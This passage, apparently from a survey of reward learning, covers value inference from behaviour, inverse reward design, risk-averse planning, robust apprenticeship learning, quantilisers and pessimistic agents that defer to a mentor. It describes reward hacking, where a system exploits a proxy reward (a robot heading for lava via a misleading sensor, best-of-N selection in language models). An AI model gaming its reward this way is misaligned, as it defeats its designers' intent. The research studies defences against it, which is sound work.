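These calculations don't use the person's behaviour, so the agent flips the same coin whether the person has chosen A a thousand times or B a thousand times. Robust choice can help when observation has narrowed the set of possible reward functions, but here observation has ruled none out. A designer who wants a better guarantee therefore has to make a normative assumption, which no decision rule can replace.

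One NIPS reviewer considered this bound the least original part of the paper, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. The published version credits them.

### What one weak assumption buys

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument on an online forum. A commenter there suggests assuming that people are much better than random at getting what they want. Even the weaker assumption that they do at least as well as chance can make a large difference.

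Suppose a person always takes A when the alternative is B. If they do at least as well by their own values as they would by choosing at random, A must be worth at least as much to them as B. This excludes the reversed reward (−1, 1), under which B is worth more than A, and an agent that takes A has no regret under any of the remaining candidate reward functions.

With three actions, the same assumption is less informative. If A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and C is worth −1, a random choice averages 0, so someone who takes A does exactly as well as chance but 1 point worse than if they had taken B. With ten actions, A could be worth about −0.78, one other action 1, and the remaining eight −1. A random choice then also averages about −0.78, so someone who takes A again matches chance but does 1.78 points worse than if they had taken the best action.

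| Number of actions | Smallest regret the agent can guarantee with no assumption | Smallest regret if the person does at least as well as chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.78 |

The last column shows the regret an agent can guarantee by copying the person, and no other policy can guarantee less. So the assumption removes all the regret when there are two actions, but hardly any when there are ten. Real decisions usually have many more options, most of them terrible, so a person can do better than chance and still fall far short of the best option.

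The assumption that a person's choices beat chance can also be wrong. If Alice wants Bob to win at poker, calling is probably a mistake by her own values, because he is unlikely to hold the four tens. An assistant that assumes she beats chance on this hand will conclude that she wants money. In the choice between A and B, an agent that wrongly relies on the assumption could have a regret of 2, while the coin flip would have limited it to 1. A reply to the commenter raises the same worry on a larger scale. If people's actions are, in some way nobody yet understands, making the future worse than random actions would, an AI system that makes this assumption might infer that they want that future.

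A commenter on *Reward learning summary*, a short post that restates the argument, proposes another method. It would score each planner by the average reward it earns across randomly chosen reward functions, and treat high-scoring planners as more probable because, the commenter reasons, evolution tends to produce competent planners. This would count heavily against a planner that ignores rewards and even more against one that seeks the lowest reward. But a perfect planner scores highest, so the method favours the explanation in which people want whatever they do and never make mistakes.

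### How many assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann think learning values may still be possible. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. By the theorem, they can't have derived these judgements from behaviour alone, so they must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of these, combined with enough data, would let an AI system infer the rest. Armstrong later wrote that a few would probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists expect.

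In the discussion of his forum post, Armstrong is more cautious about how easily anyone could state the assumptions needed. A commenter there argues that a single observation already rules out a lot. That morning the commenter picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he considers this enough to reject the reversed reward. Armstrong agrees that particular reward functions are easy to exclude. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always irrational rules out all the degenerate explanations. But countless others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and he suspects that somebody who kept adding examples until only the sensible one was left would in effect have written it by hand.

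The commenter answers that some harmful reward functions may remain, but that they would make up a much smaller share of the candidates. This helps a designer who averages over the candidates and can justify the weights, but not one who uses minimax regret, because a single harmful candidate can still determine the worst case.

A more direct assumption is a limit on how far people fall short of the best available policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer to declare this limit, ε, for each person the system observes. The system then keeps every reward function under which that person's policy is within ε of the best available. With several people, it takes the intersection of their sets.

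If ε is 0.5 in the choice between A and B, and the person always takes A, then B can be better by at most 0.5. Copying the person guarantees a regret of at most 0.5, however many actions there are. The agent can lower this bound to 0.4 by taking B 20% of the time. Its regret is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 if B is better by 0.5, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 if A is better by the full 2 points.

Kim and colleagues prove that several imperfect people can sometimes reveal the best policy even if none of them comes close to following it. This happens, roughly, when every seriously wrong reward function conflicts with at least one person's limit. But behaviour never rules out a reward function that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to avoid choosing it.

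Their guarantee also assumes that the declared limits don't exclude the reward functions they are trying to recover. The limit of 0.5 protects the person in the example, but that person's behaviour doesn't show whether the limit is correct. If B is better by 2 points, the agent that takes B 20% of the time has a regret of 1.6, which is worse than the coin flip.

Other researchers make equally important assumptions, sometimes in passing. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) sets aside as trivial the case in which a player's behaviour doesn't depend on the player's reward, which corresponds to the driver who wants nothing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret approaches zero over time, it can in general identify at most the person's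 preferred action in each state. If it instead assumes Boltzmann choice, it can bound the error in the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

Small errors in such assumptions can have serious consequences. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a learner can become severely misaligned by even slightly confusing what people value for its own sake with what they value because it leads to something else.

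Economists who estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices face the same trade-off. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that predictions about new policies or environments depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, but can be accurate when those assumptions are approximately right.

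## Inverse reward design and risk-averse planning

People's behaviour reveals their values only under some assumption about how the two are related. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes such an assumption about one narrow kind of behaviour, writing a reward function for a robot. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good results in the environments they have in mind. The reward function a designer writes, known as the proxy reward, is then evidence about the one the designer intended, but it is little evidence of how the designer would reward things those environments didn't contain. Much of the later research on robots that act cautiously when unsure of their reward builds on this paper or responds to it.

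In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward that favours quick routes and keeping off the grass. After she deploys the robot, it comes to a patch of lava. The classifier wasn't trained on lava and labels it arbitrarily, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary too. A robot that maximises this reward as written may drive into the lava.

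Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. Someone who says "some of the apples are red" usually means that not all are, because otherwise they would have said "all". Similarly, the robot can consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else. If she had wanted the robot to cross grass freely, she would probably have written a different reward. But she was thinking of places without lava, so she had no reason to write a different reward whether she hated lava or loved it.

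### Working back from the proxy reward

The method describes each route by its features, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of them. If *w*\* lists the true weights and φ̃ lists the average features of the robot's behaviour in training when it plans with the proxy reward, then

P(proxy | true) ∝ exp(β *w*\* · φ̃)

The product *w*\* · φ̃ is the true value of that training behaviour, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. This is the Boltzmann model again, except that the options are reward functions instead of actions.

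Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each dirt cell costs 1. On Alice's training map, one route to the target crosses six dirt cells, and the other crosses two dirt cells and one grass cell. Alice writes a value of −8 for grass, so the robot takes the all-dirt route, which is worth 4 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the robot plans perfectly and that Alice could only have written −8 or −1. With β = 1, the chance that she writes −8 depends on the true value of grass as follows.

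| True value of grass | Value of the dirt route | Value of the grass route | Chance that Alice writes −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| −1 | 4 | 7 | 5% |

If the robot considered both true values equally likely beforehand, it now gives −8 a probability of about 95%. In general, it uses Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | proxy) ∝ P(*w*) · exp(β *w* · φ̃) / Z(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the prior probability of the weights *w*, and Z(*w*) is the sum of exp(β × true value) over every reward function Alice could have written. In the example, the dirt route contains no grass, so exp(β *w* · φ̃) is *e*⁴ under both candidates. The robot therefore learns about grass only from Z, which includes what the other proxy reward would have achieved.

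The exact number Alice wrote doesn't matter. If her options had been −20 and −1 and she had written −20, the robot would have taken the same route in training and drawn the same conclusion.

Neither training route contains lava, so the value of lava doesn't affect exp(β *w* · φ̃) or Z. The robot's beliefs about lava so stay as they were in the prior, even if Alice's reward gives lava a specific number.

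### Approximating the normaliser

Calculating Z exactly is usually impossible, because a designer could write infinitely many reward functions and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One takes a random sample of reward functions, plans with each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate *w* itself in the sample helped.

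The other approximation adds up over the routes the robot could take, instead of over the rewards Alice could write:

Z(*w*) ≈ (Σ over routes ξ of exp(*w* · φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. In Alice's case, with β = 1, this gives the same answer as before, because each of the two rewards she could write leads to one of the two routes.

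### Lava or gold

Now suppose the deployed robot can take either a short path with three dirt cells and one cell of an unfamiliar kind, or a long path with six dirt cells. The unfamiliar cell could be worth −5, 0 or +5, with equal prior probability.

| | Cell worth −5 | Cell worth 0 | Cell worth +5 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 2 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

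Inferring that the cell's value is uncertain isn't enough to make the robot avoid it, because a robot that maximises the average still takes the short path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which penalises options whose value is uncertain. Their version samples reward functions from the robot's beliefs and applies maximin to the sample. This robot takes the long path, gaining 2 points if the cell was lava but losing 3 if it was worth nothing and 8 if it was gold.

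Under minimax regret, the robot would take the short path, because its largest possible regret is 2 points there and 8 on the long path. The cell's worst possible value therefore matters more under some rules than others. The next table shows how low that value must fall before each rule favours the long path, with the middle value held at 0.

| Rule | If the best possible value is 5 | If the best possible value is 50 |
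|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | Below −3 | Below −3 |
| Minimax regret | Below −11 | Below −56 |
| Highest average | Below −14 | Below −59 |

Under worst-case planning, the size of the possible gain makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) develop this idea.

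### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland, where a robot moves up, down, left or right. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared their robot with one that took the proxy reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each entered lava.

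In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain, but the training map had no lava. The researchers picked the proxy rewards at random, so the value they gave to lava was arbitrary. The literal robot relied on that value, while the robot using inverse reward design inferred that any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training.

Another condition modelled reward hacking, in which a system earns a high proxy reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that throws out dust to collect it again. The robot had two sensors, which always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as grass on the first sensor and the same reading as the target on the second. A robot whose proxy reward relied on the second sensor could head for the lava. But a reward based on the first sensor would have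 worked just as well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that matched on both sensors.

In a harder version, the robot received no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the simulated designer forgot about lava. In one variant, the designer used 1,000 samples to fit a linear formula that predicted these scores directly from the 50 numbers. In another, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains, then attached the scores to its labels.

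The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. The results were similar when the reward used the 50 numbers directly, even though nothing in the data marked lava as a separate terrain. Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. The cautious robot also had to infer its uncertainty from labels that lacked much of the original information.

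These experiments show that the method can avoid a danger the designer forgot, but they don't measure how much performance the robot loses by being cautious. All the unfamiliar terrain was lava, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The experiments also didn't include a robot that made the same inferences but maximised average reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from worst-case planning.

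### One worst case per trip or per step

The robot can find the worst-case reward function once for the whole trip or separately at each step. Suppose the short path now has three dirt cells, a purple cell and an orange cell, and the robot has sampled two reward functions. One makes purple worth −5 and orange +5, and the other swaps those values.

Under either reward function, the path is worth 10 − 3 − 5 + 5 = 7 points, so a robot that applies one reward function to the whole trip takes it. A robot that assumes the worst at each step counts −5 for both cells. It values the path at 10 − 3 − 5 − 5 = −3 points, so it takes the long path, which is worth 4.

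No single reward function in the sample makes both cells bad, so the step-by-step robot guards against an outcome it has no reason to expect. Regan and Boutilier required a single reward function for all steps for much the same reason. However, in a preliminary comparison in Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust.

They suspect this happened because the robot works with a limited sample of reward functions. If it takes the minimum over the whole trip, it needs one reward function that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. Suppose there are four unfamiliar terrains, and each is bad in a third of the sampled reward functions, independently of the others. Only one reward function in 81 makes all four bad, so a sample of 50 has about a 46% chance of including one. The step-by-step version only needs the sample to include,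 for each terrain, at least one reward function that makes it bad, and a sample of 50 almost certainly will. The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because the robot can assign each cell its worst reward and then plan as usual.

In either version, a larger sample makes the robot more cautious, even if its beliefs stay the same. If the robot gives lava a 1% chance of being dangerous, a sample of 50 reward functions will miss the danger about 61% of the time, while a sample of 500 will miss it less than 1% of the time.

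### What the robot compares its options with

Like maximin in general, worst-case planning needs a common zero point for all the reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try three reference points.

The simplest option is to give the starting position a value of zero under every reward function. The robot then tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Another option is to subtract the value of the robot's training behaviour, so that the robot tends to do what it did in training.

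These can lead to opposite choices. Suppose every route in training ended at the target, so the robot couldn't learn whether the trip was worth making. The target might be worth 10 points or 1. In deployment, the robot can take a familiar route with six dirt cells or stay at the start.

| Reference point | Option | Score if the target is worth 10 | Score if the target is worth 1 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
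| Starting position | Go | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Starting position | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training behaviour | Go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training behaviour | Stay | −4 | 5 | −4 |

The robot stays under the first reference point and goes under the second.

The remaining option compares each route with all the others available. Under each reward function, the robot subtracts

*c* = log Σ over routes ξ of exp(*w* · φ(ξ))

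This quantity is usually close to the value of the best route, so a route's score is roughly the negative of its regret. In the lava-or-gold example, the short path's lowest score is about −2.1 and the long path's is about −8.0, so the robot takes the short path across the unfamiliar cell. With either of the other reference points, it takes the long path, assuming the training route had six dirt cells.

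In the preliminary comparison, the robot did best when it used its training behaviour as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route similar to one from training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

The method can fail if none of the robot's candidate reward functions comes close to the true one. All the candidates in the paper are linear (weighted sums of features). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that linear candidates could fail if the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue.

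Suppose a robot's reward is a linear function of color. Yellow is an equal mixture of red and green, so the value of a yellow target is the sum of the weights on red and green. If training has established that the target is worth 10 and green grass is worth −2, the weight on red must be 12. Every linear reward function that fits the training data therefore makes red lava worth 12, which is more than the target. Worst-case planning can't help, because none of the robot's candidate reward functions makes lava bad.

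The model of the designer can also be wrong, because it treats mistakes as independent, whereas real designers may make the same mistake every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors and experiments on human designers to future work. They also note that the robot has to solve many planning problems to infer the reward, which makes the method hard to use in complex environments.

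### Caution short of the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that avoiding a patch of red floor because it could be lava is often too conservative. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern has much less to fear. Their method lets the designer decide how cautious the robot should be. It maximises

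λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (average return in the worst cases)

where both averages are over the robot's beliefs about the reward. The second average is the conditional value at risk, a measure that financial firms use. The designer chooses what share of cases counts as the worst, such as 5%, and sets λ between 0 and 1.

In the lava-or-gold example, suppose the risk measure covers the worst third of cases. The short path scores 7λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2 + 5λ and the long path scores 4, so the robot takes the short path if λ is above 0.4. Unlike the worst case in a sample, this measure doesn't become steadily more pessimistic as the sample grows. But it depends on the prior, because the robot has to know which outcomes make up the worst third.

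Brown and colleagues tested the method on a small grid of red and white cells, where the robot saw one demonstration that kept to the white cells. They set λ to 0, so only the worst 5% of cases counted. When the robot considered its own return, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might be penalized too and a detour would cross more of them. When it considered its return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided all red cells, because the demonstrator had also crossed white cells and any penalty for them mattered less in the comparison.

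Brown and colleagues also report that the method can handle thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, once the robot has a sample of reward functions. That version requires a finite list of states and actions and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) remove these restrictions in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm tries out the current policy and scores the same runs under every sampled reward function, which takes extra computation but no extra runs. It then adjusts the policy to improve a mixture of the average score and the scores under the worst reward functions. They report that it outperformed other leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous.

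### Tests beyond gridworlds

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the inference with people. Participants wrote a separate reward for each of several training environments, and the system combined them using the model from inverse reward design. Thirty people took part in a gridworld study and 60 in a study of a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 70% less regret in new environments.

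The gridworld study also found that treating a single reward, written for all the environments, as evidence worked better than taking it literally, though writing separate rewards worked better still. In both studies the robot maximised average reward, so the improvement came from the inference, not from caution. The task was also easier than real reward design because the researchers showed participants the behaviour their rewards were supposed to produce.

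Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) studied a closer equivalent of the lava problem in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. They trained a ground robot in a simulated three-dimensional village, using demonstrations instead of a proxy reward. A person drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. They then tested it on three routes where it could encounter mud. The table shows averages over five runs.

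| Method | Share of the trip in mud (routes 1, 2, 3) | Path length (routes 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Bayesian method, uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Bayesian method, informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

The standard method left the weight on mud at its initial value of zero and learned a negative weight for grass, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian robot avoided mud completely on the second and third routes. This made the second route more than 60% longer but made no clear difference to the length of the third.

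Ellis and colleagues present the robot's avoidance of mud as risk-averse behaviour, but their figures suggest that it resulted from a pessimistic prior rather than from planning for the worst case. Their method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight only if a measure of uncertainty, which runs from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.99. Mud scored 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so the robot used the average weight for mud in both cases. That average was negative largely because the possible weights ran from −2 to 1. With a threshold of 0.95 and the uniform prior, both mud and grass would have received a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

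In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) applied the inference to a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into another lane among other vehicles and obstacles. Their system used its uncertainty about the reward to find road situations where the current proxy might fail, and showed them to the designer. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed with situations chosen at random or by difficulty. But the system had a model of the car's dynamics and could plan quickly. They consider it intractable to run reinforcement learning for every candidate reward, and leave open how to combine their method with reinforcement learning efficiently.

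*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead describes the uncertainty with a single number, *r*, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour. It then derives the worst reward function that fits this assumption. The designer no longer has to model how people write rewards, but the guarantee depends on *r* and on the choice of reference policy.

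## Measuring safety against a human or default policy

One version of inverse reward design scored each route against what the robot had done in training. A designer can turn that comparison into a requirement that the agent do at least as well as a baseline policy under every candidate reward function. The baseline might be what a person already does, or a default such as doing nothing.

If V_R(π) is the expected return of policy π under candidate R, the requirement is

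V_R(π) − V_R(baseline) ≥ 0 for every R in the identified set

This is the unanimity rule from the spare room example, with the baseline in place of waiting, so it needs no common zero point or scale. The agent can always meet the requirement by following the baseline.

An agent that meets the requirement never has more regret than the baseline would have had, but that regret may still be large. For example, if the driver takes the coast road because they never noticed the motorway, an assistant could meet the requirement by keeping them on the coast road.

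### A game against the unknown weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, look for the policy that beats an expert by the largest margin in the worst case. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights *w*. If μ(π) lists how much of each feature a policy collects on average, with later amounts discounted, the problem is

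*v*\* = max over π of min over *w* of *w* · (μ(π) − μ(expert))

An apprentice chooses a policy, and then an adversary chooses the feature weights. The weights must sum to 1 and can't be negative, so the designer has to know in advance that more of each feature is good. If the apprentice imitates the expert, the difference in value between them is zero for any weights, so *v*\* is never below zero.

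It can be higher. Suppose a courier's reward depends on punctuality and careful handling, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Punctuality | Careful handling | Gain over the expert | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Hurry | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 and −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Take care | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 and +0.3 | 0 |
| Hurry 37.5% of the time, otherwise take care | 0.65 | 0.75 | +0.15 and +0.15 | +0.15 |

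The adversary puts all the weight on whichever feature gained least. The mixture gains 0.15 on both features, so the apprentice beats the expert by 0.15 without knowing how much each one matters.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such mixtures by repeated play. It starts with equal weights, finds the best policy for them, shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The apprentice then picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

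They tested it in a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. For comparison, they ran Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm, which is designed to match the expert's feature counts.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
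| Playing the game against the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, who aims for cars and grass | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Playing the game against the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

In Syed and Schapire's driving experiment, the apprentice drove more safely after watching the worse driver. The adversary may put all the weight on speed, so an apprentice that must never do worse than the fast expert has to drive fast, and it then hits some cars. The bad expert was slow and crashed constantly, so almost any policy was an improvement, and the apprentice drove at medium speed without collisions. It did the same when the algorithm ran with no expert.

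### When robust choice becomes copying

The apprentice improved on the experts because it knew the sign of every weight. Suppose instead that the identified set contains −*w* whenever it contains *w*, and let *d* = μ(π) − μ(expert). The apprentice's gain over the expert is *w* · *d* under *w* and −(*w* · *d*) under −*w*, so it does worse than the expert under one of them unless *w* · *d* is zero.

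The worst case is therefore negative unless *w* · *d* = 0 for every candidate. If the candidates span every direction in which the features can vary, this requires *d* = 0, so only policies that match the expert's count on every feature are optimal. The courier's mixture, which gained 0.15 on each feature, loses 0.15 if punctuality has a weight of −1 and handling a weight of 0.

Pairing each reward with its reverse also produced the half-maximal regret bound for an agent that knows nothing about the planner. Here the agent has a baseline to fall back on, but it can only copy that baseline. Syed and Schapire reach the same result by adding a negated copy of each feature, which forces *v*\* to zero. They recommend this for any feature whose sign the designer doesn't know. An apprentice set up this way with the bad expert would hit other cars about as often as the expert did.

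Partial knowledge of what people value doesn't always improve the worst case. Suppose the courier's apprentice knows that punctuality is good but not whether customers want careful handling, perhaps because it costs them extra. Hurrying 75% of the time and taking care otherwise gains 0.3 on punctuality and leaves handling unchanged. This policy can't do worse than the expert and will usually do better. But its worst-case gain is still zero, because some candidates give punctuality no weight, so maximin ranks it equal to imitation. A designer who wants the improvement has to add a tie-breaking rule.

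Copying an expert introduces its own errors. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010), a learner predicts the expert's action in each state and is wrong a fraction ε of the time. The lost value is at most proportional to √ε in general, but to ε when the expert is close to optimal. If both constants were 1, a learner with a 1% error rate could lose up to 10% of the value in general, but only up to 1% with a near-optimal expert.

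### Quantilisers

A designer who doesn't know the sign of every weight may still believe that a proxy reward is roughly right, and that whatever it leaves out can only make an action worse. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantiliser for this situation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantiliser starts from a baseline distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of the baseline's probability, and picks at random from those actions. With *q* = 1 it copies the baseline, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

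Suppose people clear a blocked drain in a thousand equally common ways, one of which bursts the pipe. If a burst pipe counts as a harm of 1, the baseline's average harm is 0.001. The proxy rewards fast drainage and may rank the bursting method first, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 methods the proxy ranks highest, so it bursts the pipe at most 1 time in 100 and its average harm is at most 0.01.

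The same bound holds for any cost that is never negative. Quantilising makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline, so if the cost averages *C* under the baseline, it averages at most *C*/*q* under the quantiliser, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly.

A quantiliser gets the highest proxy reward of any method with the same guarantee. If a method made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the default policy, an adversary could put all of the hidden harm on that action and break the bound. Within that limit, a quantiliser earns the most proxy reward by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as it can.

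The best *q* depends on how large the hidden cost might be. Suppose the baseline's actions have proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction *q* of actions then has an average proxy reward of 1 − *q*/2. Subtracting the largest possible hidden cost, *C*/*q*, gives the value the agent can guarantee, 1 − *q*/2 − *C*/*q*.

| Average hidden cost under the baseline (*C*) | Best *q* | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value of copying |
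|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.499 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the baseline is very safe, the quantiliser can guarantee nearly twice as much as imitation. This advantage shrinks as the baseline gets more dangerous, and at *C* = 0.5 the quantiliser should simply imitate the baseline.

Language-model developers use a related method when they generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With *N* responses, this makes no response more than *N* times as likely as it was under the baseline model. The baseline is usually a fine-tuned model, as in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The method can select bad responses if the score is accurate only for the baseline's typical responses, a problem that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to fix.

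### Where the quantiliser's bound fails

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose somebody presses random digits on a keypad, and one ten-digit code shuts down a hospital's power supply. The chance of entering the code in ten presses is 1 in 10 billion. An agent that quantilises each press with *q* = 0.1 always presses the digit its proxy ranks highest. If the proxy favours the code, the agent is certain to enter it, even though each correct digit is only ten times as likely as under random pressing.

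The agent could instead rank whole sequences and pick one from the top 10%, which restores the original bound but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose it makes 100 independent decisions, each with proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. Copying earns about 50 points. Quantilising each decision separately earns about 95, but quantilising the whole sequence earns about 55, because few random sequences have a total far above 50.

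The agent can safely quantilise one decision at a time if each decision does its own harm and the total harm is the sum. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of this kind and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for planning over many steps. The keypad example violates the assumption because no single press does any harm.

Hidden benefits are another problem. *When to use quantilization* compares strategies according to what the proxy might leave out:

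- If the hidden part can only lower an action's value, but by any amount, quantilising gives the best guarantee. Sometimes the best *q* is 1, which means copying.
- If hidden losses have a fixed limit and hidden gains don't, the agent should either take the action with the highest proxy reward or copy the baseline, depending on the size of the limit.
- If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the baseline gives any guarantee.

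The last case resembles the game in which every *w* comes with its negative. If half of a person's ordinary actions have hidden benefits worth 1,000 points and the other half have equally large hidden harms, the hidden effects average zero, but a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* considers this the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because an ordinary action can have complex effects far into the future. It leaves it to experiments to determine whether any important real task fits the one-sided model.

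The baseline distribution also has to contain something better than the person's usual action. If an accurate model of a person predicts a single action with 99% probability, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 will take that action at least 90% of the time, even if the alternatives are better.

### An agent that assumes the worst about its world

The quantiliser's designer has to supply a baseline distribution. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns about the baseline by asking a mentor to act in its place. The mentor could be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

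Unlike the courier's apprentice, this agent receives rewards as it acts. It keeps a probability for each of a countable set of world-models, which predict its observations and rewards. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and only the third predicts that flipping an untested switch would be a disaster. With β = 0.85 the agent ignores that model and may flip the switch, but with β = 0.95 it includes the model and won't flip the switch.

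To decide whether to defer to its mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus some random positive noise. Values run from 0 to 1. If the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4 and the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

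Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one, that its set of mentor-models includes the mentor's true policy, and that observed rewards never fall below some small positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as an explosion in a particular laboratory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. This copy fits the evidence until the event occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among its models. Any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent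 either picks another plan or defers.

The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* · *w*)

where *w* is here the prior probability of the true world-model and *c* is the twin's probability relative to it. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, the designer needs a β of 0.9999999 to keep the chance below 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise *w*. But *c* may be smaller for events that take more computation to recognise, and the designer can't calculate it for an event nobody has described. The event must also fall within a chosen complexity class.

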